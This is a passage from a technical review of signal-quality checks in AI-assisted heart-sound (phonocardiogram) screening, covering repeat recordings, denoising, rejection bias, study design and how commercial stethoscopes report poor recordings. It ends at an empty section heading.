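In *The Feasibility of Ultra-Sensitive Phonocardiography in Acute Chest Pain Patients*, Schnaubelt, Eibensteiner and colleagues (2022) recorded heart sounds from about 100 people in a Viennese emergency department. Each lay in a quiet room for a three-minute recording with four breath holds. The device produced a result for 74% of patients on the first attempt, another 5% on the second and 1% on the third, so repeating the recording helped only about a quarter of those whose first attempt failed. Most of the others had a problem that another attempt would not fix.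 Some could not follow the breathing instructions, and the researchers stopped other recordings because of an irregular or very fast heartbeat.

If a quarter of repeat recordings succeeded instead of half, referring everyone whose repeat failed would still find 46 or 47 of the 50 people with disease in the invented example, but it would take 398 referrals instead of 312. Repeats may work better where noise is the main problem, because a noisy room can become quiet before the next recording, while an arrhythmia will usually still be there.

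Few patients go without a score in calmer settings. In *Coronary artery disease risk reclassification by a new acoustic-based score*, the same device gave a score for 2,334 of 2,473 patients (94%). The other 139 had no score because of noise or weak heart sounds (34), arrhythmia (27), algorithm errors (60) or missing clinical information (18), and the analysis left them out.

Each repeat also adds another chance of accepting a bad recording. Tang's quality classifier wrongly accepted 3.9% of unusable recordings. If its errors were independent, someone who could only make unusable recordings would have about an 11% chance of having one accepted within three attempts. This is another reason to change the position or the device after two or three failures.

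Reanalysing a recording with looser limits is not a substitute for making a new one. The dog app reanalyses a recording up to twice, relaxing its quality thresholds each time. This recovers some heart rates, and the app lowers the quality score of any result that needed a later pass. Using the same approach to screen for murmurs would accept the recordings in which noise is most likely to hide a murmur.

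### Feedback during the recording

An app can also warn the user before the recording is over. *Noise detection in smartphone phonocardiogram* (2017) describes an early demonstration on a Nexus 5 phone attached to a low-cost stethoscope. The app used the repeating pattern of the sound's envelope to detect noise as the sound arrived, and discarded the noisy parts. Its sensitivity was 79% and its specificity 71%, so it misjudged 21% of one kind of sound and 29% of the other. If the larger error applied to clean sound, the user would need to record about 14 seconds of clean sound to keep ten. The extra seconds would matter little in a continuous recording, but letting through a fifth of the noise would be more serious.

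The best evidence that feedback helps comes from pulse recordings. Fernstad, Svennberg and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of a novel smartphone-based photoplethysmographic method for ambulatory heart rhythm diagnostics*, asked 280 people treated for an irregular heart rhythm to record their pulse at home at least twice a day for 30 days. Each person held a fingertip on the phone's camera for a minute while the app gave live feedback on their technique.

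Partway through the study, the developers revised the feedback. The share of unusable recordings fell from 4.4% (559 of 12,826) among the first 196 people to 0.04% (2 of 5,179) among the last 84. Sensitivity, calculated without the unusable recordings, rose from 98.7% to 99.8%, so the revision seems to have improved the usable recordings too. Over the whole study, people who didn't own a smartphone had more unusable recordings than those who did, but this was not the case after the revision.

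The two groups took part at different times and were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may have contributed to the drop. Those differences are unlikely to explain all of it, because the drop is so large. *External validation of a machine learning-based classification algorithm* reports almost the same result, 4.1% before and none after, but it used software to judge the same recordings, so it is not a second test of the feedback.

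Heart sounds are harder to record than a fingertip pulse because the user has to find the right spot on the chest. Live feedback could lead them away from it if the score is based on the rhythm of S1 and S2, because that score is highest where those sounds are loudest, which may not be where a murmur is. An app should therefore choose the position first and use live feedback only to improve the recording there.

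### Referring people who cannot be recorded

Some people will never give a usable recording, and some groups have their recordings rejected more often than others, so a programme needs a route that doesn't depend on the recording. Direct referral is the safest. In the invented example, 200 of the 312 referrals are direct, and one in 20 of those 200 people has disease.

Asking a doctor to listen first would reduce the number of echocardiograms but find fewer cases. Using the accuracy that Theriault-Lauzier's team reports for general practitioners, a doctor would detect about four of the ten diseased people in this group and refer 59 healthy ones. The software, using the noisy recordings, would detect six and refer 76 healthy people. Neither option is much use, so it makes more sense to send the person to a trained operator with a better stethoscope, if one is nearby.

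The software should report a failed recording as a separate result. Eko's manual lists "poor quality heart sounds" alongside "no murmur detected", and in the newer version one classifier assesses recording quality and another checks the good recordings for murmurs. An app that showed "no murmur detected" for failed recordings would falsely reassure the people recorded.

### Removing the noise

Software can try to clean a noisy recording instead of rejecting it. A denoiser estimates the heart sound beneath the noise and produces a new recording. *SSC-UNet* uses a neural network that compresses the sound and rebuilds it. Because clean recordings are hard to get, the researchers trained it on noisy ones. They added more noise to each recording and trained the network to reproduce the recording as it was before, by minimising the average squared difference between that recording and the network's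 output.

This kind of training can erase a murmur. When noise leaves several waveforms possible, their average is the output with the smallest expected squared error. A murmur largely cancels out in that average, as it does when software averages heartbeats, but S1 and S2 are strong enough to remain.

The usual measure of success, the SNR of the output, barely registers the loss. Suppose S1 and S2 fill a fifth of each beat, and a murmur with a tenth of their amplitude fills another 30%. The murmur then has about 1.5% of the energy of S1 and S2. A denoiser that removed all the noise and the whole murmur would still have an output SNR of about 18 dB. The researchers' network averaged 18.8 dB on recordings with hospital noise at 10 dB. (The abstract gives 12.98 dB for this case, but the results table lists that figure for hospital noise at 0 dB.)

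A denoiser can also add sounds that the heart did not make. *SSC-UNet* calls this hallucination and says that networks do it to reduce their training error. A network fills gaps with what its training data usually had there. In this study's data, 800 of the 1,000 original recordings came from the four classes of valve disease, so a network trained on them might add a murmur to a noisy gap in a healthy person's recording.

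To reduce such errors, the researchers added a second training goal that keeps altered copies of the same recording close together in the network's internal representation and pushes different recordings apart. This lowered the output SNR in hospital noise at 0 dB from 14.0 to 13.0 dB. They accepted this because they judged that the network added less sound that wasn't in the original recording, but their direct evidence is a comparison of spectrograms from one normal recording. They did not count how many murmurs disappeared or appeared.

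They did test whether a separate classifier could still recognise the disease. It scored over 99% on clean sound, but its sensitivity fell to 27% in hospital noise at 10 dB and recovered to 88% after denoising. Much of that gain may reflect how poorly the classifier handled noise. Maity's model, with only a band-pass filter, had a sensitivity of 84.3% in hospital noise ten times as strong. As in Wu's bone-conduction study, the test clips may also have overlapped the training clips, because the 1.5-second clips start only 0.08 seconds apart.

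The denoiser is too slow for live use and handles changing noise poorly. A developer who uses a denoiser should run the quality check on the original recording, because denoising can make an unusable recording look clean. They should also add noise to recordings of faint murmurs and of healthy hearts, then count how many murmurs the denoiser erases and how many it creates.

### Training on noisy recordings

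A third option is to leave the noise in and train the diagnostic model to cope with it. Some strong systems, such as McDonald's 2022 competition entry, have no separate quality check. Zhang, Ayyar and colleagues took this approach early on in *Segmental Convolutional Neural Networks for Detection of Cardiac Abnormality* (2016). They trained on 76,509 heartbeats cut from the PhysioNet 2016 recordings, before the organisers had marked the worst recordings as too noisy. Their network classified each beat separately and called a recording abnormal only if the share of abnormal beats exceeded a threshold. A cough that spoiled two beats out of twelve would therefore rarely change the result, but steady noise would affect all twelve.

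The best version of the network was 87.5% accurate, compared with 84.6% for a support vector machine that used hand-designed features, a difference of about nine recordings in a test set of roughly 300. The network detected more abnormal recordings (86.7% against 78.3%) but correctly identified fewer normal ones (88.4% against 92.2%). The researchers trained both models on noisy recordings, so the comparison shows the advantage of the network, not of noisy training. They also wanted a third label, "unclassifiable", to call in a person when noise dominated a recording.

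Ladislaus's team tested noisy training and found mixed gains, besides the extra false alarms it caused in mild spikes. HMS-Net scored about six points higher on the competition's measure in white noise at 0 dB, but the improvement varied so much between groups of patients that it could be due to chance. In every condition reported, the BiLSTM improved under a majority vote but got slightly worse under its own rule, which relies on the recording most suggestive of a murmur. A developer should therefore test noisy training with the rule the product will use to combine results.

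Better performance on noisy recordings can also reduce how many the software should reject. In the invented example, if training raised sensitivity and specificity on the noisy recordings from 60% to 75%, then without any noise check the software would find 42 of the 50 people and make 194 referrals. That is the same result as recording again and using the noisy answer when the repeat fails, but without the 400 repeats. With the starting costs, 75% is still just below the 80% limit for accepting noisy recordings. If a repeat cost 0.25 instead of 0.05, the limit would be 74%, and accepting them would cost less than repeating them.

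## Testing whether rejection improves diagnosis

Most accuracy figures for quality checks measure agreement with human graders. They don't show whether a screening programme with a check finds more valve disease, or sends fewer healthy people for echocardiography, than the same programme without one. Few researchers have compared heart-sound diagnosis with and without a check, and those who did also changed other things at the same time.

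### CardioPHON with and without its check

Despotovic, Pocta and Zgank (2025), in *CardioPHON*, built a quality check and a diagnostic model together and reported diagnostic results with and without the check. They trained the check on 8,359 recordings from four collections, using the grades from Tang and colleagues' project. They calculated 416 features for each recording, kept the 20% most informative about the grade, and averaged the probabilities from three classifiers.

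The check was 93.3% accurate. It accepted 95.8% of the acceptable recordings and rejected 86.2% of the unacceptable ones, so it let through about one bad recording in seven. As in Tang's study, the researchers split the data by recording rather than by person, so these figures are probably too high. The published figures also imply that about 74% of the test recordings counted as acceptable, but fewer than half should have under the cutoff the researchers describe, which is Tang's. They may have used a looser cutoff, which would make the check more lenient than it seems.

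They then ran the check on the CirCor collection, where it removed more than 25% of the recordings. The diagnostic model classified each person's overall diagnosis as normal or abnormal. The researchers trained it in three ways: on everyday sounds only, on heart sounds only, or on everyday sounds and then heart sounds. They tested each version with the sound alone and with the person's age group, sex, build and pregnancy status added, giving six set-ups. The main measure was the score from PhysioNet's 2022 competition, which estimates the average cost per person of screening and treatment, so lower is better.

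| Training sounds | Personal details added | Cost without check | Cost with check | AUROC without check | AUROC with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | No | 13,503 | 12,415 | 0.627 | 0.638 |
| Everyday | Yes | 12,780 | 12,377 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Heart | No | 12,579 | 12,712 | 0.650 | 0.630 |
| Heart | Yes | 12,536 | 12,124 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
| Everyday, then heart | No | 12,342 | 12,113 | 0.656 | 0.651 |
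| Everyday, then heart | Yes | 12,125 | 11,877 | 0.676 | 0.664 |

The cost fell with the check in five of the six set-ups, and by about 3% on average across all six. Despotovic and colleagues conclude that the check improved almost all of their models. But the AUROC rose in only one set-up, stayed the same in one and fell in four, so in most set-ups the models ranked people no better after the check.

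The results without the check cover the whole test set, while the results with it cover only the recordings it accepted. The researchers also removed rejected recordings from the training data. A lower cost with the check could therefore come from better training, easier test recordings, or a change in which patients remained in the test set.

The cost score depends heavily on the share of abnormal people left after rejection. In the competition's formula, a person with an abnormal diagnosis costs 10,000 if the software flags them and 50,000 if it misses them, while a normal person costs only a share of the expert's time. The best CardioPHON model flagged 79% of abnormal people and cleared 45% of normal ones. At those rates, a fall in the share of abnormal people in the test from 51% to 49% would lower the cost by about 420, which is more than the average improvement of about 375 in the table.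 The AUROC doesn't depend on that share, which may be why it moved the other way.

The changes in AUROC in the table, which range from a fall of 0.020 to a rise of 0.011, are too small to count as evidence of harm. The test set has fewer than 500 people, and removing a random quarter of them would typically shift the AUROC by about 0.014 in either direction.

There is also a limit to how much any noise check could help with this task. The CirCor collection has 755 people with an abnormal diagnosis, but the specialist heard a murmur in only 305 people in the whole collection, so at least 450 of the abnormal group (60%) had no confirmed murmur. Many of them probably had disease that was inaudible even in a clean recording.

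### The sampling rate

The best CardioPHON model used no quality check. It had a lower cost (11,107 compared with 11,877) and a higher AUROC (0.693 compared with 0.664) than the best model with the check. Despotovic and colleagues attribute the difference to the sampling rate. Their check works on recordings with 1,000 samples a second, because the graded recordings came at that rate, and they ran the diagnostic models at the same rate when they tested the check. The best model used the original 4,000 samples a second, which preserves the highest murmur frequencies that are lost at the lower rate.

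Their results support this explanation. Without the check, raising the sampling rate from 1,000 to 4,000 samples a second improved the cost and the AUROC in all six set-ups. The average cost fell by about 830, more than twice the improvement that came with the check.

They suggest building a new quality model for the higher rate. A simpler experiment would be to run the existing check on a 1,000-sample copy of each recording and give the diagnostic model the originals of those that pass. The check's result applies to the recording, whatever rate the diagnostic model uses. They report no such test, so the best diagnostic model has never been tested both with and without the check.

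To find out where any gain comes from, a developer could train one model on all the training recordings and another on only the accepted ones, then test both on the full test set and on its accepted recordings. If the model trained on accepted recordings does better on the full test set, the check is useful for preparing training data, even if the finished product never rejects a recording.

### An early result from 2017

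An earlier workshop paper, *On Solving the Class Imbalance Problem for Clinical Decision Improvement Using Heart Sound Signals* (Ukil, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2017), reported a much larger gain from discarding noisy PhysioNet 2016 recordings before classifying the rest as normal or abnormal. The noise detector learned a boundary around clean recordings and treated anything outside it as noisy. Because real noisy examples were scarce, the researchers tuned the boundary with artificial ones, made by joining stretches of clean sound, random noise, motion artefact and mains hum. The software labelled a noisy recording "uncertain", and the plan was to record that person again.

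The normal-or-abnormal classifier was built on 853 recordings and tested on 2,300. The reported relative gain from discarding noisy recordings was more than 25%, and the reported accuracy was 82%.

The paper doesn't state how many recordings the software discarded, but the reported gain implies a minimum if it refers to accuracy. In that case, accuracy without the check was at most about 66%. To raise an unchanged classifier's accuracy from 66% to 82%, the software would have had to discard at least a fifth of the recordings, even if the classifier had got every one of those wrong. The competition's organisers had marked only about 9% of the training recordings as too noisy, so either the check rejected a much larger share or the gain refers to some other measure.

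Even 82% is a modest result on this collection, because labelling every public recording normal would be right about 79% of the time. The team also built the noise detector with 1,203 recordings from the same 3,153 that supplied the 2,300 test recordings, so at least 350 were used for both. The study is an early example of rejecting noisy recordings, but weak evidence that doing so improves diagnosis.

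### Keeping every recording

Other researchers, such as McDonald, Gales and colleagues (2026) in *Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening*, use every recording regardless of its quality. Their team recorded 1,767 patients in British hospitals and primary care, with a median age of 74. Every patient had an echocardiogram, 94% on the same day as the recording. The team counted mild or worse stenosis and moderate or worse regurgitation as significant, and 793 patients (45%) had significant disease. They trained a neural network to predict the echocardiography result directly instead of the presence of a murmur.

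On a test set of 263 patients, the network had an AUROC of 0.83, a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 82%. It detected 98% of the 41 patients with severe aortic stenosis and 94% of the 17 with severe mitral regurgitation, but only 45% of the 11 with severe aortic regurgitation. Fourteen general practitioners who listened to the same recordings through headphones had a combined sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 64%.

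McDonald and colleagues argue that many earlier studies left out poor recordings and that this can inflate the results. They think their own figures are closer to what a clinic would get.

The argument about inflation is sound, but the study doesn't show that a quality check would have been useless. The team didn't report results by recording quality, so noise may have hidden some of the 28% of disease that the network missed. The noise may also have been mild, because cardiologists, physiologists and research nurses made the recordings, with the patient sitting upright and the chest bare. Experienced operators can move the stethoscope if they hear a bad signal before they start recording. The software also removed sudden spikes before rescaling the sound, which deals with one of the most damaging kinds of noise without rejecting any recordings. The same approach would face a much harder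 test if people recorded themselves at home with a phone.

The study does give an idea of how much sensitivity is lost when a check rejects a chest position. The network takes the highest probability from any position, and the team measured its sensitivity with different combinations of positions, holding specificity at 82%.

| Positions used | Aortic stenosis found | Mitral regurgitation found |
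|---|---|---|
| All four | 93% | 84% |
| Aortic, mitral and tricuspid | 93% | 80% |
| Mitral and tricuspid | 81% | 74% |
| Tricuspid only | 75% | 64% |
| Mitral only | 57% | 58% |

Losing the pulmonary recording made little difference, but losing the aortic one as well reduced performance on aortic stenosis by 12 percentage points. These losses are averages over recordings of every quality. A recording noisy enough to reject would contribute less than average, so rejecting it should reduce performance by less. A check that rejects an aortic recording should still prompt a repeat recording rather than let the software continue with the other three.

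### Two studies of Eko's software

McDonald and colleagues point to two evaluations of Eko's murmur software. In *External evaluation of a commercial artificial intelligence-augmented digital auscultation platform*, Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues (2025) tested it on 1,029 people at one American medical centre, who all had an echocardiogram right after the recording. Of 4,081 recordings, 79% were good enough for the software to analyse. Sensitivity for any valve disease was 39.3% and specificity was 82.3%. For moderate-to-severe or severe disease, sensitivity was 88.9% for aortic stenosis and 63.3% for mitral regurgitation.

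The narrow confidence intervals around the overall figures are consistent with a sample of about 3,300 recordings, which is close to the number the software accepted and three times the number of people, so the researchers seem to have scored each accepted recording separately. This would help explain the 39.3% sensitivity, because a murmur audible at only one position would count as missed at the other three. It would also mean that the rejected fifth of recordings affected neither sensitivity nor specificity. If the software rejected 21% of recordings from people with and without disease alike, and every rejection counted as an error, sensitivity would be 31% and specificity 65%.

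Citations of the result can leave out the rejected recordings. Abbaoui and colleagues list the software's sensitivity as 39% and its specificity as 82% without mentioning that it analysed only four-fifths of the recordings. The journal has published a correction to the evaluation and, in August 2025, a reply to that correction, so the exact figures are best checked against all three.

In *Deep Learning Algorithm for Automated Cardiac Murmur Detection*, Chorba, Shapiro and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier test of Eko's software in four American clinics and hospitals, and are more open about what the rejected recordings might mean. Their network has three outputs: murmur, no murmur and inadequate signal. The software first compares the "inadequate signal" output with a fixed threshold, and looks for a murmur only if the recording passes. Operators had already made a second attempt at some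 recordings, because the study encouraged this when the sound was poor.

The software rejected 226 (13%) of the 1,774 recordings that cardiologists had annotated. The cardiologists had also rated these 226 as low quality. On the other 1,548, the software detected murmurs with a sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 91.4%.

For valve disease, the researchers compared people with moderate-to-severe or worse disease with people with healthy hearts. In the test for aortic stenosis, they left out 8 of 81 people with the disease and 13 of 185 without it, because neither the aortic nor the pulmonary recording was good enough. Among the rest, sensitivity was 93.2% and specificity 86.0%. They then recalculated both figures counting every rejected person as an error, an approach known as intention to diagnose. Sensitivity fell to 84% and specificity to 80%. For mitral regurgitation, sensitivity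 fell from 66% to 57% and specificity from 95% to 69%.

### What the rejected people do to the result

Chorba and colleagues call the intention-to-diagnose figures extreme, because the software would be very unlikely to get every rejected recording wrong. They argue that the figures that exclude rejected people best describe the test for an individual patient, since the doctor sees "inadequate signal" rather than a wrong answer. They accept that these figures could be too high for a whole population.

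This is a good but partial reply to McDonald and colleagues' objection. A doctor who has just seen "no murmur" wants to know how reliable that answer is, which can be measured only on accepted recordings. But someone planning a screening programme wants to know how many of the people with disease it will find, which depends on everyone who attends, including those whose recordings are rejected. Testing a device on the recordings it accepts is therefore fair if the study also reports how many it rejected and what happened to those people.

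The link between the two figures is simple:

$$\text{Se}_{\text{all}} = a\,\text{Se}_{\text{acc}} + (1-a)\,\text{Se}_{\text{rej}}$$

Here a is the share of people with disease whose recordings the check accepts, Se_acc is the sensitivity among them, and Se_rej is the share of the rejected people with disease whom the programme finds in some other way. If a is 75% and Se_acc is 90%, the overall sensitivity can be anywhere from 67.5% to 92.5%, depending on Se_rej. Specificity is calculated the same way, using people without the disease.

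Where the programme falls in that range depends on what it does with rejected people. Chorba's published percentages are enough to calculate the effect for that study. For mitral regurgitation, they imply that the software rejected 11 of 79 people with the disease and about 49 of 179 without it.

| How the rejected people count | Aortic stenosis: sensitivity / specificity | Mitral regurgitation: sensitivity / specificity |
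|---|---|---|
| Left out | 93% / 86% | 66% / 95% |
| All as errors | 84% / 80% | 57% / 69% |
| All referred for echocardiography | 94% / 80% | 71% / 69% |
| All treated as having no murmur | 84% / 87% | 57% / 96% |

The "all as errors" row is a useful lower limit, but no real programme would get those results, because it would have to clear the rejected people who are ill and refer those who are healthy. The two rows below it show real policies, which give very different results from the same software and recordings. For mitral regurgitation, referring everyone with a failed recording would find 11 more people with disease and send about 49 more healthy people for an echocardiogram.

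Rejection was also a weak sign of health at the mitral position, where the software rejected 14% of people with mitral regurgitation and about 27% of those without it, perhaps because a loud murmur gives the software something to recognise. For aortic stenosis the rates were 10% and 7%, but only 21 people were rejected, so the difference could be due to chance. Chorba and colleagues also checked whether the software was rejecting recordings with faint murmurs. Nine recordings from people with severe disease had a murmur that at least one cardiologist graded as the faintest kind, and the software accepted and correctly flagged all nine. This is reassuring, but the sample is very small.

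STARD, the guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, asks researchers to state how they handled indeterminate results, meaning those that are neither positive nor negative. The EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, which explains this item, encourages researchers always to report how often such results occurred and why, along with any failures to complete the test. It notes that some tests give indeterminate results in up to 40% of cases, and that ignoring them can bias the accuracy figures if they don't occur at random. STARD lets researchers leave these results out, treat them as a separate category, or count them all as wrong or all as right to show the worst and best cases.

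For a heart-sound check, a study that follows the guideline would report how many people with and without disease were rejected, the reasons, and how many had successful repeat recordings. With those figures, a reader can build a table like the one above for any policy.

### A fair test

None of these studies shows whether a check improves diagnosis, because none compares results for the same people with and without the check. One group is enough for this comparison if the operator records everyone and the software stores the check's result and the diagnostic model's output for every recording, including the rejected ones. The researchers can then work out what the programme would have done with and without the check.

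Everyone in the study needs an echocardiogram, including people whose recordings failed the noise check. If only people with accepted or flagged recordings have one, researchers can't tell how much disease there was among those whose recordings were rejected. The people who read the echocardiograms shouldn't know the software's results. In Chorba's study, the readers didn't know who was taking part, while in McDonald's they could see the stethoscope findings.

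Researchers should fix the rejection threshold, the diagnostic threshold and the follow-up for failed recordings before they see any results. McDonald and colleagues chose their diagnostic threshold after seeing their results. This is common, but it makes the sensitivity and specificity at that threshold look a little better than they would in a new group.

A second recording might improve diagnosis even for people whose first recording passed the check. If only people with rejected recordings get a second one, part of any improvement may come from having an extra attempt rather than from using the check to decide who needs one. The operator should therefore also repeat the recording for some randomly chosen people whose first one passed. The study should keep every attempt, because discarding the rejected recordings would hide how much extra work the check caused.

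The results then need more than one comparison:

| Programme to compare | What it shows |
|---|---|
| No check, answer from the first recording | The starting point |
| Check on, with the planned repeats and referrals | The total effect of the check |
| Random rejection of the same share, with the same repeats and referrals | Whether the check picks the right recordings |
| No check, with a lower diagnostic threshold that gives the same number of referrals | Whether the extra echocardiograms alone explain the gain |

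The comparison with random rejection matters most when the programme refers rejected people. Suppose the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, and the programme sends a random fifth of people straight to echocardiography. The programme's sensitivity rises to 84% and its specificity falls to 64%, although nobody has checked recording quality. A useful check must do better than this with the same number of rejections. The researchers should repeat the random draw many times, because a single draw can be lucky. If the check does clearly better than the range of random results, it is rejecting recordings that the software tends to get wrong.

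The main results should be the number of people with disease found and the number of referrals, out of everyone who came.

This kind of test can be relatively small because each person serves as their own comparison. McDonald and colleagues compared their software with the general practitioners using McNemar's test, a paired test that counts only the people for whom the two methods disagree. With the accuracies and repeat success rate in the invented 1,000-person example, the study would need about 155 people with valve disease to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. That means about 3,100 people if 5% have the disease, or about 350 in a hospital group like McDonald's. Studying the hospital group would cost far less, but its patients tend to have more severe disease and louder murmurs, which are harder to mask with noise, so the test could miss a benefit that exists in ordinary screening.

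A paired test doesn't show how the check changes operators' behaviour. Operators who know the software will catch a bad recording may take less care with the first attempt, or they may learn from the rejections and take more care. To measure this effect, researchers would have to randomly assign clinics to use the software with or without the check.

Part of this can be tested without new patients. McDonald and colleagues have 6,479 recordings, with an echocardiogram for every person, and rejected none. Anyone with access could run a quality check on them and see whether the network's errors are concentrated in the recordings the check rejects. The same comparison is possible with Chorba's data, because that network calculates a murmur score for every recording, including those it labels inadequate. Measuring how often a second attempt succeeds after the check rejects the first would still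 need a new study, since neither dataset was built to show this.

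## Whose recordings are rejected, and what happens in use

A quality check can help a screening programme overall and still reject recordings from some groups of patients far more often than others. Some rejections are correct because the heart is hard to hear through the patient's chest. In other cases the recording is clean, but the check wrongly classifies a murmur, an irregular rhythm or a baby's fast heartbeat as noise. The patient gets no result either way. A better device or operator helps only in the first case, because the second requires changing the check.

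### Loud murmurs

Tang's classifier detects hiss from the high-band share of power, which is the feature most likely to give a false alarm on a murmur. Suppose S1 and S2 fill a fifth of each beat, and a murmur with half their amplitude fills another 30%. The murmur then supplies 27% of the recording's power. If all of it lies above 200 Hz, the high-band share rises from almost nothing to 27%. Hiss with about 80% of the power of the heart sounds would raise the share by the same amount.

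A murmur recurs in every beat, so the periodicity features stay high and may keep the recording from being rejected. This depends on how many murmurs the training data contained.

Checks that segment the sound can also mistake a murmur for bad segmentation. One feature in *Real-Time Multi-Level Neonatal Heart and Lung Sound Quality Assessment for Telehealth Applications* measures the size of the waveform's jumps between samples in systole and in diastole, then divides the difference between the two values by the value for both phases together. A result above 0.8 counts as a sign of bad segmentation. If the two phases last equally long, a systolic murmur exceeds that limit when it makes the jumps in systole more than about 2.5 times as large as those in diastole.

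This is only a possible mechanism, because no published study appears to have measured how often these features reject clean recordings of murmurs. In Chorba's study, Eko's software rejected people with mitral regurgitation less often than people without it, but its network was trained on murmurs and inadequate signals together, so it could have learned to tell them apart. A developer could test a particular check on recordings that several experts call clean, comparing rejection rates for people with and without murmurs. The CirCor collection, with 305 people who have murmurs, is large enough for this.

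### Irregular rhythms

Atrial fibrillation lowers the periodicity features, which measure how regularly the heartbeat repeats. Suppose S1 makes a bell-shaped peak in the loudness curve with a standard deviation of 35 milliseconds. If the gap between beats varies by about 30 milliseconds, the average match between one S1 and the next is 86% of what it would be in a perfectly regular heart. If the gap varies by 150 milliseconds, as it easily can in atrial fibrillation, the match falls to 31%, even in a recording with no noise.

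There is some direct evidence, but it concerns whole devices, not single features. Irregular heartbeats were one reason some patients got no score in the Vienna emergency department and in the larger study of the same device. The clearest evidence that a check can mistake an irregular rhythm for noise comes from ECGs, where Mao's network was much more likely to reject a clean recording if it showed atrial fibrillation.

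These rejections can disproportionately affect the people screening is meant to find. For *Automatic Diagnosis of Left Valvular Heart Disease Based on Artificial Intelligence Stethoscope*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) recorded 514 patients on the heart wards of a hospital in Guangzhou, China, then trained their software on the first 304 and tested it on the other 210. In the test group, 12 of the 26 people with aortic or mitral valve disease had atrial fibrillation, compared with 27 of the 184 without valve disease. If a check rejected 40% of people with atrial fibrillation and 10% of everyone else, it would turn away 24% of those with valve disease and 14% of those without. In the training group, atrial fibrillation was about equally common in people with and without valve disease, so the imbalance would vary between clinics.

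### Obesity and lung disease

Body fat and the overinflated lungs of emphysema weaken the heart sound before it reaches the sensor, while noise from the room and the operator's hand stays the same. If the heart's loudness curve halves in height, its variance falls to a quarter, so an autocorrelation peak of 0.8 in a thin person would be 0.5 in a heavier one. In lung disease, wheezes and harsh breathing can also raise the high-band share. Both features are mostly working as intended, because these recordings are worse.

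The best direct evidence on obesity comes from the Echoes app, where users with the highest body weight were less likely than others to have made a good recording after three attempts. Lung disease could plausibly cause recordings to be rejected too, but there is no measured rejection rate for it.

Zhou and colleagues warn that obesity, emphysema and the severity of valve disease may affect their software's performance, but they don't report results for those groups. They could hardly have tested the effect of obesity, because the average body mass index (BMI) was 23.2 in the training group and 24.6 in the test group. If BMI was normally distributed, about ten people in the training group and 15 in the test group would have been above 30. Lung disease was common enough to study, with 59 cases in the training group and 57 in the test group. In the training group, 36% of people with valve disease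 also had lung disease, compared with 13% of those without, but in the test group lung disease was no more common among people with valve disease. Trained researchers made every recording in quiet surroundings.

*A Comparison of Electronic and Traditional Stethoscopes in the Heart Auscultation*, a Lithuanian pilot study, recruited patients with a body mass index above 30. But it compared how well doctors heard murmurs with each type of stethoscope, so it can't show how often software would reject the recordings.

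*Feasibility of detecting aortic stenosis with mobile phone auscultation data* covers 248 people in the American state of Maine, with a median age of 73, of whom 40% were obese. The researchers left out nine others because a phone malfunctioned, but nobody because of poor sound, noise or mistakes in recording. Running a quality check on these recordings would show whether it rejects those of obese people more often, and whether the diagnostic software could have used the rejected recordings anyway.

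### A check rebuilt for newborns

Noise-free recordings from newborns can fail a check designed for adults, because many newborns' hearts beat too fast for the simple rule on heartbeats per window. Tang's software looks for a repeating beat at up to 200 beats a minute, and some newborns' hearts beat faster than that.

The newborn study rebuilt the check using 60-second recordings from the right front of the chest in preterm and full-term babies at a Melbourne hospital. Software removed recordings damaged beyond recovery, and the researchers then picked out ten-second segments by hand, which left 207 segments from 119 babies. Both steps made the recordings cleaner than those a nurse would make on the ward.

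Each segment received one grade for the heart and another for the lungs, because a loud, clear heartbeat is noise to someone listening for breathing. The team gave the software 400 features, including:

- The number of S1 and S2 peaks in each window, with an expected range of 9–14 for newborns instead of the original 4–8.
- The power between 295 and 406 Hz, where crying is easiest to identify.
- The length of a heartbeat, searched for between 70 and 220 beats a minute, and of a breath, between 15 and 80 breaths a minute.

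An earlier version, which only sorted heart recordings into high and low quality, was 93% accurate and outperformed each of the published methods it drew on. This is the closest there is to direct evidence that adapting a check to newborns helps. Rebuilding the check did not solve the problem, though, because the newer software still rejected about a quarter of the acceptable recordings.

The team also compared the grades with heart and breathing rates from hospital monitors, using 30 recordings from ten babies in intensive care. Only high-quality recordings gave heart rates with an average error below five beats a minute, the limit for clinical use. This supports using the grades for monitoring, but it doesn't show whether the software would accept a clean recording of a baby with a heart defect and a loud murmur.

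Studies of older children can avoid the hardest recordings. *Automated analysis of heart sound signals in screening for structural heart disease*, which tested murmur software on 98 children in Helsinki, excluded those who didn't cooperate well enough. A school or clinic that screens every child would also have to record the ones who cry or wriggle.

### What products do with a poor recording

Eko's murmur software labels a recording as poor instead of reporting whether there is a murmur, and the stick-on recorder for coronary artery disease prompts the user to record again. When the sound is poor, Eko's software for detecting a weak heart can use the ECG that the stethoscope also records.

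That software looks for an ejection fraction, the share of blood the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, of 40% or less. *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope* sets out how it handles poor signals:

| ECG | Heart sound | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Good or poor | Reports "poor ECG signal" and gives no result |
| Good | Poor | Uses the ECG alone |
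| Good | Good | Combines both |

This is sensible when the heart sound adds little to the answer. According to *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes*, the ECG is the main input and the heart sound is secondary. But none of the software's three possible results indicates a poor heart sound. A doctor could take "normal ejection fraction detected" as a sign that the whole recording was good, when the sound might be useless for detecting a murmur. An app that tests for both ejection fraction and murmurs should show a separate quality result for each test.

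Other systems try to clean the sound and then classify it. The one Zhou and colleagues describe rescales the recording, reduces noise and goes straight to classification. The whole process takes about 91 seconds without manual input. Abbaoui and colleagues list another commercial stethoscope, Sanolla's VoqX, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 92% for aortic stenosis in 256 patients. Their table covers accuracy and regulatory status but not unusable recordings. A clinic choosing a product should ask the maker what share of recordings the software rejects, what the screen then shows, and whether the published accuracy includes those patients.

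### The 357-patient study

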